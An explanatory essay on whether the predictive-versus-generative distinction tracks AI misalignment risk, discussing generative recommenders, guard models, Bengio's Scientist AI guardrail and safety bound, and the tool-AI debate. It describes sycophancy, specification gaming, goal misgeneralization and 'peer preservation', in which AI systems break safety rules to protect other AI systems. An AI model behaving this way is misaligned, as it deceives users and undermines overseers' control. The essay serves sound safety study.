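# Does the difference between predictive and generative AI tell us anything about misalignment risk?

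## What "predictive", "generative" and "misaligned" mean

Companies, journalists and researchers commonly sort AI systems into two broad families, predictive and generative. A predictive system takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns a label, score or ranking. A generative system produces new content, such as text, images or computer code. Either kind might be misaligned, which means that it competently does something other than what its designers or users intended.

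People concerned about AI disagree about whether predictive or generative systems are more dangerous. Some think a system that only predicts is about as safe as AI can be. Others reply that predictive systems already do more harm, because banks, courts and hospitals act on their scores. Still others think the kind of output matters much less than how independently a system acts. The dispute is hard to settle without clearer definitions. "Generative" in particular has two meanings, and some ordinary systems are generative under one but not the other.

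### The everyday distinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the everyday distinction between predictive and generative AI in a Princeton Engineering interview about their book, *AI Snake Oil*. They use "predictive AI" to mean algorithms that forecast what people will do or what will happen to them, which governments and companies use to make decisions about those people. They help decide who gets a job, who gets bail and how many days in hospital an insurer will pay for. Generative AI means systems like ChatGPT. Narayanan calls the two kinds of AI "two very, very different technologies", and Kapoor adds that predictive AI rests on tools that are decades old.

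Business usage is wider. TechTarget's *Generative AI vs. predictive AI* counts sales forecasts, fraud detection, maintenance schedules and recommendation systems as predictive, and associates them with structured data, meaning tables of past events. Both usages classify a system by its output form, which anyone can establish without knowing how the system works internally. A system that produces a number, a category or an ordering is predictive, and one that produces a paragraph or a picture is generative.

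### The technical distinction

Statisticians had a different distinction long before chatbots, and it concerns what a model learns. Write x for an input, such as an email, and y for its label, such as "spam". The expression p(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared two ways of arriving at it. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly. A generative classifier learns how inputs and labels occur together, p(x,y), which amounts to learning what the inputs in each class look like, p(x|y), and how common each class is, p(y). It then works back to the label with Bayes' rule:

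p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. This indirect method seems wasteful, and Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve a classification problem directly and never to solve a more general problem first.

A small spam filter shows the steps. Suppose it has 1,000 old emails to learn from, 200 of them spam and 800 legitimate, and takes account of only two words. "Winner" appears in 60 of the spam messages and 8 of the legitimate ones, "meeting" in 10 and 240. Counting gives the whole model:

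| | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all email, p(y) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of containing "winner" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Chance of containing "meeting" | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A new email contains "winner" but not "meeting". Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another within a class, so it multiplies their probabilities. This gives p(x|spam) = 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 and p(x|legitimate) = 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. Multiplying by each class's share of the mail gives 0.057 for spam and 0.0056 for legitimate mail. The filter then applies Bayes' rule, dividing the spam figure by the total (0.057 / 0.0626), and returns a 91% probability of spam.

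We can also use the same table to generate a new, very short email. We pick "spam" with probability 0.20 and, if we do, include each word with the probability in the spam column. Logistic regression, the discriminative counterpart of naive Bayes, cannot generate emails because it does not record how often a word like "winner" occurs in spam or in other mail. It fits a weight for each word and a constant, adds the constant to the weights of the words present, and converts the sum into a probability that the email is spam.

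### Where the two meanings come apart

The spam filter is predictive in everyday terms because it returns a probability, and TechTarget lists naive Bayes among the algorithms of predictive AI. In the technical sense, however, naive Bayes is the textbook example of a generative classifier.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are both predictive and generative, because they generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). During basic training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Each prediction is a classification with a very long list of classes. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the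 third given the first two, and so on. A model that predicts every next token is therefore also a generative model of text, p(x), and drawing one token after another from its predictions produces new text.

A language model can also be used as a classifier. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained one with a label token at the start of every text. To classify a new text, they ran it through the model once for each possible label and chose the label that made the text most probable. This is the spam calculation with a neural network in place of the table. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also tested a method that uses less compute. They put the label at the end, so that the model reads the text once and predicts the label as the next token. They call this "pseudo-generative" because the model trains like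 a language model but classifies without comparing p(x|y) across labels.

Commercial products use the shortcut too. Alibaba's Qwen3 rerankers, which put search results in order, are built from a general language model. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model receives an instruction, a query and a document, and the software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The software calculates a relevance score by weighing one against the other, and the user sees only the resulting ranking, not any generated text. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) extends the method to images and video, with a prompt stating that the answer can only be "yes" or "no".

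Engineers have switched some guard models, which check a chatbot's answers for unsafe content, from generating text to predicting a probability, without changing the models' job. The first version of HaloGuard read the exchange and wrote out a label as text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the word-producing part of a language model with a small linear layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability that the answer is unsafe. The aim was to save computation, because a guard that judges an answer while the chatbot is still writing it needs a verdict at every token, and generating a label each time would multiply the computation. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guard models from Alibaba that includes both a version that generates its verdict and a version that scores each token as it arrives.

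### Recommenders that generate

Recommendation systems used to be the clearest large-scale example of predictive AI. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes the usual design as a cascade of scoring models, in which early stages narrow a huge catalogue and later stages score the remaining items using more information about the user. Several companies are now replacing the cascade with a generative model that produces the recommendations.

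The best-documented case is OneRec, which the Chinese video platform Kuaishou presented in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Every video gets a code of three tokens, ordered from coarse to fine, so that similar videos have codes that begin the same way. The model takes a user's history and generates the code of a video to show next, one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. Software then looks up the video. At the time of the report, OneRec handled about a quarter of all requests in the main sections of Kuaishou's two apps, and the time people spent in those apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%.

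OneRec still contains a predictor. It is first trained on videos that the old recommender chose to show, and a model that only imitates those choices cannot do much better than the old recommender. Kuaishou's engineers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns a high reward. For a sample of users, the generator produces 512 candidates, and a separate model scores each one by predicting responses such as clicks, likes and long views. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce the candidates that scored highly.

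*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a different combination at Yandex Music, in which one model generates the codes of candidate items and a scoring module inside the same model ranks them. The generator's probabilities determine which items enter the pool but do not affect the final ranking. In a live experiment, this single model replaced a cascade with more than 15 candidate generators, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%. Even the item codes are not specific to generative or predictive systems, since *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use them as input features in conventional ranking models.

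OneRec's users still see a feed, and its technical label is ambiguous. It models the next video (y) given the user's history (x). This is p(y|x), which is discriminative by Ng and Jordan's definition. But if the video's code counts as content, OneRec is generating it. A chatbot's reply to a prompt can also be described either way. When the list of possible labels is long enough, picking a label is hard to distinguish from composing an answer.

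### Misalignment and what it is not

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives a widely applicable account of misalignment, in which the system "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper distinguishes this from three other sources of harm. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm, as when a hacker uses it to attack infrastructure. In a mistake, the system cannot tell that its action will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and systems, with no single one at fault.

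Shah and colleagues read "knowingly" very broadly, so that it can apply even to a credit score. The reason for the harmful output only has to lie in the model or its training, where one could in principle detect it. Their first example is a decision system that disproportionately rejects loan applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to the applicant's protected status. The broad reading matters for comparing predictive and generative AI, because under a definition that required plans or desires, most predictive systems could not count as misaligned, whatever they did.

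A system can end up doing the wrong thing competently in several ways. One is specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective by means the designers did not intend. Sycophancy is a familiar example. Developers reward an assistant when human raters approve of its answers, and raters tend to approve of answers that match their own views, so the assistant learns to agree with people. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, users asked for comments on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's assessment matched the user's opinion 80% of the time.

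Proxy pursuit doesn't require such a trick. A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers optimize in place of what they want. The *OneRec Technical Report* states that nobody has a good definition of a "good" recommendation, and that the industry uses clicks, likes, comments and watch time instead. A feed can raise those numbers exactly as planned, by showing videos that people click on, and still serve its viewers badly. The line between proxy pursuit and specification gaming is blurred, and DeepMind's definition of gaming includes both because it covers any reward or training data with the wrong incentives.

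Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It can happen even when the objective is right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, the agent did well by following an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it too. It avoided obstacles as well as before but was penalised repeatedly, although its training had never rewarded a wrong order. The definition doesn't require the agent to have a goal represented inside it, and it covers any learned function from inputs to outputs, including classifiers.

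The same experiment also produced a plain error. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. It had lost the ability and was no longer pursuing anything. Classifiers can also fail this way. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) kept trained classifiers and their texts fixed and changed only the padding, the blank filler that makes texts equal in length for processing. About 10% of the predicted labels changed. All the changes were in models built on GPT-2, an older language model, where the padding shifted the position number of every word.

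Some ordinary errors depend on the form of a model's output. OneRec, for example, can generate a code that matches no video, an error that a model scoring items from a list cannot make. Reinforcement learning made such codes considerably more frequent, and Kuaishou's engineers added a separate reward for valid ones. Yandex's model avoids the problem by permitting only codes in the catalogue. So even if generative systems fail more often, or in stranger ways, that alone does not show misalignment.

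People gaming a classifier from outside are different from a system gaming its own objective, though the two are easily confused because both defeat a measure. In the spam filter example, the sender could add the word "meeting" to the message about a winner. The spam figure becomes 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.003 and the legitimate figure 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0024, so the probability of spam drops from 91% to 56%. The spammer has exploited a weakness in the filter, which is still doing what its training made it do. In specification gaming, the system's own training pushes it to defeat the measure.

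### What it would mean for output form to track risk

Suppose a survey of a thousand deployed systems found misalignment more often among the generative ones. Producing content rather than scores might itself make a system more likely to end up with the wrong objective, in which case converting it to produce scores would lower the risk. Or output form might only correlate with the cause. Developers might more often give generative systems heavy reinforcement learning or the means to act without supervision, and these would cause the misalignment. Or misalignment might be no more common in generative systems, and the survey found more of it because more people look for faults in chatbots.

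Yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer because heavy smoking causes both. A doctor can learn something from the stain, but removing it doesn't prevent cancer. Similarly, a property that merely accompanies a cause can help a regulator with few inspectors decide where to look first. It stops helping when the property and the cause don't occur together, as with recommenders. An inspector who classifies OneRec as "predictive, low concern" because it returns a feed would miss that its engineers trained it much as others train chatbots, first with next-token prediction and then with reinforcement learning against a reward model.

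To test whether the output form is a cause or only a correlate, an experimenter would change only the output form and keep the data, the training and the use of the system the same. The nearest precedent is what Ng and Jordan call a "Generative-Discriminative pair", which is two classifiers from the same family of models, trained on the same examples, with one fitted to p(x,y) and the other to p(y|x). Naive Bayes and logistic regression are an example. Both separate the classes with a straight boundary, so any difference in where they place it comes from what each was fitted to maximize.

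Neural networks make such control harder. Kasa and colleagues came fairly close to it in their 2025 comparison. They used nine public datasets and three model sizes, and trained every model from scratch so that earlier training could not affect the result. Two of their five approaches used the same kind of network and differed in whether the label came before or after the text. Li and colleagues also trained everything from scratch on shared data, and found that generative classifiers relied less on features that happen to go with the right answer in the training set. For images, though, they compared a ResNet with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, so the architecture changed along with the objective.

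A larger gap is that both models in all of these experiments return a label, so the experiments vary the technical sense of "generative" but not the everyday sense. A test of the everyday sense might have one language model score loan applications in one condition and write a recommendation on each in the other, then give both to the same loan officers with the same authority to overrule. Even then, the officers would probably read a persuasive paragraph differently from a number. Some generated content also has uses that no score has, since a computer can execute a program but not a credit rating. An experimenter who holds the use fixed has to leave those uses out, and they include much of what worries people about generative systems.

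## The view that a system which only predicts is safer

Some researchers think an AI system that only answered questions about the world, and had no preference about what happened next, would be safe even if it knew far more than people do. The most detailed case for this view comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal. They call their proposed system Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts it in mathematical form and derives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

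### Why prediction might be safe

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 account of agency consists of intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such cases. They want Scientist AI to have intelligence without goals. Its affordances are also limited, since it can only return a probability.

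The first premise of the 2026 argument is that chatbots acquire goals of their own, although developers rarely set out to give them any. Bengio and colleagues call this "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may not be able to see in the system's answers. They consider it the root cause of misalignment.

Their second premise is that this agency has two sources in training. The first is imitation. A language model learns to continue text written by people, who have goals, protect themselves, seek influence and sometimes lie. A model that predicts this text well learns to reproduce all of this, and a prompt can bring out a character that no developer chose. The second source is training on downstream effects, meaning the effects an answer has after someone reads it. One example is rewarding a chatbot for answers that human raters like,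 which leads to sycophancy.

The third premise is that a predictor trained without either of these would have no preferences about what happens. It could still contain detailed information about goals. A historian can explain a swindle without wanting the victims' money, and a predictor could likewise forecast deception without deceiving anyone.

The evidence for the second premise is uneven. Sycophancy is well documented and fits the account of downstream effects, but imitation is harder to establish as a cause. In *AI SAFETY*, Lu and Bengio (2026) mention "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. This puts the rule-breaker at risk and does nothing for the user's goal, so it is more plausible as a copy of human loyalty than as a strategy. Lu and Bengio say only that imitation could explain it. Today's leading models are trained with both imitation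 and reward, so their behavior alone can't show which is responsible.

### How the predictor would work

The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. One example in the 2026 paper is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The predictor is predictive AI in both the everyday and the technical sense, but its developers would prepare the data and train it in an unusual way.

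Before training, software would sort every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would count as facts. Everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date attached. Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement, but not whether it is true. Even a greeting is stored as the fact that a certain person said "Hello!", so the predictor can learn from it without learning to greet people.

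Suppose the predictor starts with a 90% probability that the product is safe. Companies with safe products say so 99% of the time, and companies with unsafe ones say so 90% of the time. If the company says its product is safe, Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.9), or about 91%, so the statement is almost worthless as evidence. If a laboratory test then finds a fault, which happens with 5% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones, the probability of safety drops to 38%. A language model completing the company's press release would still write that the product is safe, because that is how the press release would continue.

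Most text consists of claims, so the predictor might learn only to forecast what people will say. To prevent this, the design adds a second model, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that could account for each record. If the record is that the company called its product safe, one of the proposals must be that the product is safe. The predictor assigns a probability to each proposal, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the proposals explain the records. Bengio and colleagues expect plain facts to be better explanations because a single fact can account for many reports. If a compound has a certain property, that explains what many chemists have written about it. They treat this as an assumption that engineers would have to test, for instance by asking whether a claim is true and whether someone would make it, then comparing the answers. The paper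 reports no experiments and lists requirements for the sorting software without supplying a method.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data. The prior covers an enormous range of causal theories and favors short ones. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The data then add weight to the theories that made the records likely, and the answer to a question is a weighted average over all the theories. If two theories explain the evidence equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average will show a substantial risk, whereas an ordinary neural network might have learned only the other theory and predicted no risk.

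No computer can do this calculation exactly, so a neural network approximates it. Training reduces the network's loss, which measures how far it is from the posterior and reaches zero only when the two agree. More computing power should bring them closer, so the 2025 paper predicts that Scientist AI would become safer as it grew, while agents become more dangerous. An answer counts as "honest" in this scheme, even if it is wrong, when it depends on the prior, the data and the model, and not on the effects the answer would have.

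In consequence-invariant training, developers fix the dataset before training begins, and nothing that a predictor's answers cause may influence which version of the predictor they end up with. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, saving several versions during training and keeping the one that did best in use. The predictor may learn to forecast consequences, even those of its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing them. If people later record what happened after an answer, that record can go into the dataset for a new predictor as one more observation.

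Many commercial systems would fail this test, including some that only rank items. Kuaishou and Yandex tried their new recommenders in live experiments. A company that keeps a recommender because people spent more time in the app has selected it for its effect on people, regardless of how it was trained.

The formal definition relies on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely given the prior and the past, swapping their labels turns a predictor into a mirror-image twin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the predictor and its twin the same way. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves left or right along a line, where the predictor's published forecast influences each step. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the marker toward 5, because any pull toward 5 on one side comes with an equal pull toward −5 on the other. It could still hold the marker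 at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many symmetries exist for a given harm, which the paper does not analyze. The rule also applies to the training process, so an imperfectly trained predictor could break the symmetry by accident.

The last part of the design is a guardrail that checks each answer before release. The surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a named harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and withholds the answer if the increase from releasing it reaches a threshold. Raising the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 increases the log-odds by 0.69, and raising it from 1% to 2% increases them by 0.70, so for small risks the rule depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities.

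People have to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand a determined optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think a rougher one is enough here because only the guardrail uses it. The rule also depends on silence being safe, which it would not be in an emergency room where a doctor might need a dosage immediately. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings require a separate analysis.

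### What the safety bound proves

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so if the predictor consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would let its dangerous answers through. The theorem in the 2026 paper is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. It then groups all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. At every point in training,

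probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands, which is the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, is also at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, that chance would be at most one in a million.

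The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 healthy users, always in the same direction, to let the chatbot do them severe harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

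That number is so tiny almost entirely because the errors are treated as independent, which the paper does in an illustration but not in its theorem. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. Suppose a predictor had wrongly learned that agreeing with a distressed person is always harmless. That one error could make it misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the dangerous share might be closer to one in a hundred than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper's appendix acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

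The proposed defense is that such a broad false belief would conflict with other things the predictor has learned, which would raise its loss. Under the proposal, training must also include questions about harm, so that errors on those questions count. This would make dangerous predictors less accurate on average, but the bound also requires them to be rare among equally inaccurate predictors, which depends on how real networks make mistakes.

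The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that identifies dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident, if something it does respond to happened to correlate with danger. The paper states that its rule does not exclude such accidents. Goal misgeneralization is a reason to take them seriously. The agent that followed a bot through the spheres in the wrong order was trained by reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI would avoid, but the accident came from a correlation in the training data, and that can happen to any learner.

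Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching hard for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The argument also requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail. This is not guaranteed, because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and a thousand slightly risky answers could add up to a large risk. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no hint of a hazard, the predictor won't account for it and the theorem won't cover it.

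### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, as well as misuse, such as a terrorist asking an honest predictor how to make a weapon.

These exclusions make LawZero's idea of misalignment narrower than that of Google DeepMind's researchers, which can cover even a biased loan model. A model that turned away minority applicants because its data were poor would count as making an honest mistake, and the theorem would not apply however many people it harmed. The safety of Scientist AI is therefore little evidence about the safety of the credit scores and bail algorithms now in use, which are predictive but don't follow its design.

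The view also excludes agents built around the predictor, which would be easy to build. A program could repeatedly query the predictor for what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the predicted action, and include the result in the next query. Every prediction might be honest while the program as a whole pursued the goal. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail against this, but added that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international treaties.

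### Where the line falls

All this might sound like an argument for classifiers and against text generators, but the LawZero researchers draw their line elsewhere. Their examples include classifiers with preferences and a text generator without any:

| System | Output | Where goals could come from, on LawZero's account |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained only to match the data | Label or probability | Nowhere |
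| Classifier trained with one class counted double | Label or probability | The extra weight, which acts as a preference |
| Language model trained only on human text | Text | The people it imitates |
| Chatbot trained further on human ratings | Text | The people it imitates, and the reward for pleasing raters |
| Scientist AI predictor | Probability | Nowhere, if the design works |

Developers often count one class double when one kind of error is worse than the other. If the developers of the spam filter described earlier counted every spam message twice, the email about a winner would get a 95% probability of being spam, up from 91%. The evidence would be the same, but the filter would lean toward one answer. This is a very mild sort of goal, but it shows that a system can output only a number and still fail LawZero's test.

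Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, since it has no preference about how the world turns out. But the same paper treats imitation as a source of misaligned agency. The two claims are compatible, because a model with no goals can still write what a person with goals would write, and a program that acts on that text will then act on those goals. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues emphasized the danger more. They specify that Scientist AI must not start from a pretrained language model, although they would like to see experiments with one that did.

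That requirement counts against some systems that look purely predictive. The guard model HaloGuard 2.0 returns a probability instead of words, but the rest of its network comes from a language model trained on human text. On LawZero's account, changing the output does not remove whatever the network absorbed from that text. LawZero's short-term plan has the same weakness, because it would adapt an existing language model as a guardrail until the full design is ready.

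A predictive system can also be turned into a generative one. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could get an ordinary language model's predictions from a good Scientist AI by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue that way. Choosing words by those probabilities would produce text, so a system that meets all their training requirements could become a text generator without further training.

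### The older dispute about tool AI

The hope that an AI could give advice without acting predates today's chatbots. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that a research group working on the dangers of advanced AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only shows the user its results. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky expected highly capable AI to work this way by default.

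Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, called such tools "planning Oracles". Unlike Scientist AI, Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action, and that search can turn up plans that nobody wanted. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, gave the example of someone asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources and may be more useful than all the others, so the best plan is likely to have the AI act as an agent.

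A system that only estimates whether statements are true does not perform this search. But a user could ask it which plan is most likely to succeed, and Bengio and colleagues admit that this could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking. They again propose the guardrail as the remedy.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen made a different objection, which would apply even if tools were perfectly safe. Branwen thinks people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Drivers, for example, care more about arriving than about getting good directions. Human checking is also slow. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed, and a competitor who removes the person will win.

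Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also imitate a tool by doing nothing except answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This last point is nearly true by definition, though it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. It also concerns only capability, because being able to behave like a tool does not make an agent as safe as one.

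The commercial half of the prediction has held up well. Lu and Bengio themselves describe AI as moving from chatbots that answer questions toward agents that work out how to reach a given goal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) say in *Aren't AIs just tools?* that companies are making AI more agentic because their users want it. They also think that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers intend this. Branwen and the LawZero researchers even agree about imitation. Branwen had thought the idea that a tool might contain something like an agent was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of agents.

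LawZero answers Branwen by separating the part that acts from the part that must be honest. Ordinary software, which people can read and audit, would hold the goal and propose actions, and the predictor would only forecast what each action would do. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the surrounding software decides whether to go ahead. Bengio and colleagues also dispute that research needs an agent. A predictor could identify the experiments most likely to reduce its uncertainty, and people could carry them out. Some of AI's best-known scientific successes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, came from systems that don't pursue goals in the world.

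This deals with the worry that a predictor would be useless, but the competitive problem remains. A company could probably improve the whole system by training the predictor on how well the agent performed, which consequence-invariant training forbids. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would no longer cover a predictor trained this way. They also state in their 2025 paper that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks. If Branwen is right that acting makes a system more intelligent, agents trained without restrictions will eventually become more capable than a guardrail that has never acted. The guardrail has a better chance of keeping up if prediction from fixed data supplies most of an AI's intelligence, as it has for language models so far.

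## The view that predictive systems do more harm

Scientist AI is still a proposal, but courts, hospitals and employers have used simpler predictors for years. Narayanan and Kapoor think these predictors do more damage than chatbots. In the Princeton Engineering interview, Narayanan quoted a rule from the security expert Bruce Schneier: "if it's in the news, don't worry about it." He argued that the news covers exotic risks and leaves out harms that happen every day. He also said predictive AI has "by far" the most impact on people's lives, even though generative AI gets the attention.

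### The case against predictive AI

The main examples given for this view come from health care, hiring and bail. *AI Snake Oil* describes a case in which an algorithm predicted that an 85-year-old American woman would be ready to leave care after 17 days. When the 17 days were up, she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurer stopped paying anyway.

Companies sell hiring software that scores candidates' personalities from a 30-second video. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) says he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether such scores predict job performance. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate, one tool gave the same video a much higher score. Many employers also buy from the same vendor, so a candidate who scores poorly may be turned down for one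 job after another.

The bail tools estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, reports that Narayanan put their accuracy below 70% and called this "only slightly more accurate than the flip of a coin". The comparison is loose, because an accuracy figure means little unless one knows how common the outcome is. If 30 of every 100 defendants would reoffend, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 70% of the time.

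Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect predictive AI to improve much. Two defendants may have the same age and criminal record, though one is remorseful and the other is planning his next crime. No tool that uses only age and record can tell them apart. Generative AI, by contrast, has improved every year. In 2024 they still called it immature and unreliable. By August 2026, Narayanan thought it "very useful for every knowledge worker" and said that the "snake oil" criticism largely did not apply to it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*). He remained skeptical of high-stakes forecasts about people.

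### Seven recurring flaws

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, makes the argument in more detail. It criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. A college uses such a system if it admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if its software imitates past admissions officers, because that software predicts no future event. Spam filters and guard models also fall outside the definition, so the criticism covers only part of predictive AI.

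Wang and colleagues looked through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones for close study. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. Only some of these flaws are misalignment:

| Flaw | Example | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The target differs from the aim | A bail tool predicts arrests, not crimes | Misalignment |
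| Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it | A kidney score favors patients whose kidneys fail young | Misalignment or outside gaming, depending on the case |
| Good predictions lead to poor decisions | A college tries to retain a student who is moving to another city | Borderline |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Courts use a bail tool where violent reoffending is much rarer | Error |
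| Outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool misses most cases of sepsis | Error |
| Performance differs between groups | False alarms are more common for Black defendants | Mostly injustice |
| People cannot contest decisions | Dutch parents had no recourse against false accusations of fraud | Injustice |

The first flaw is the clearest case of misalignment. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, and its stated purpose is to estimate pretrial risk. Nobody can observe every crime, so its developers had it predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again within two years. Police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, so even a model that predicted arrests perfectly would overstate the risk posed by people in the heavily patrolled ones. A health-cost algorithm has the same flaw, because it predicts what patients will cost instead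 of how much care they need.

The paper applies Goodhart's law to two different situations. In the first, COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment to send them a message. A defendant who guesses the right answer is like the spammer who adds the word "meeting", and the problem is an input that is easy to fake. In the second, a score predicted how long each kidney patient would live after a transplant, and its designers wanted to give priority to those who would live longest. Because younger patients tend to live longer, someone whose kidneys failed early would have had a better chance of a transplant, which gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys. The score could have been right about every patient, with no one cheating, and still worked against the purpose of the transplant program. This was one reason the proposal failed.

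Whether the third flaw counts as misalignment depends on what the designers intended. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma had a low risk of readmission, which was true because doctors tended to put them in intensive care. The model's predictions would become dangerous only if staff used them to give asthma patients less care. The designers got what they wanted if their goal was accurate forecasts, but accuracy was a poor proxy if they wanted to know who needed care.

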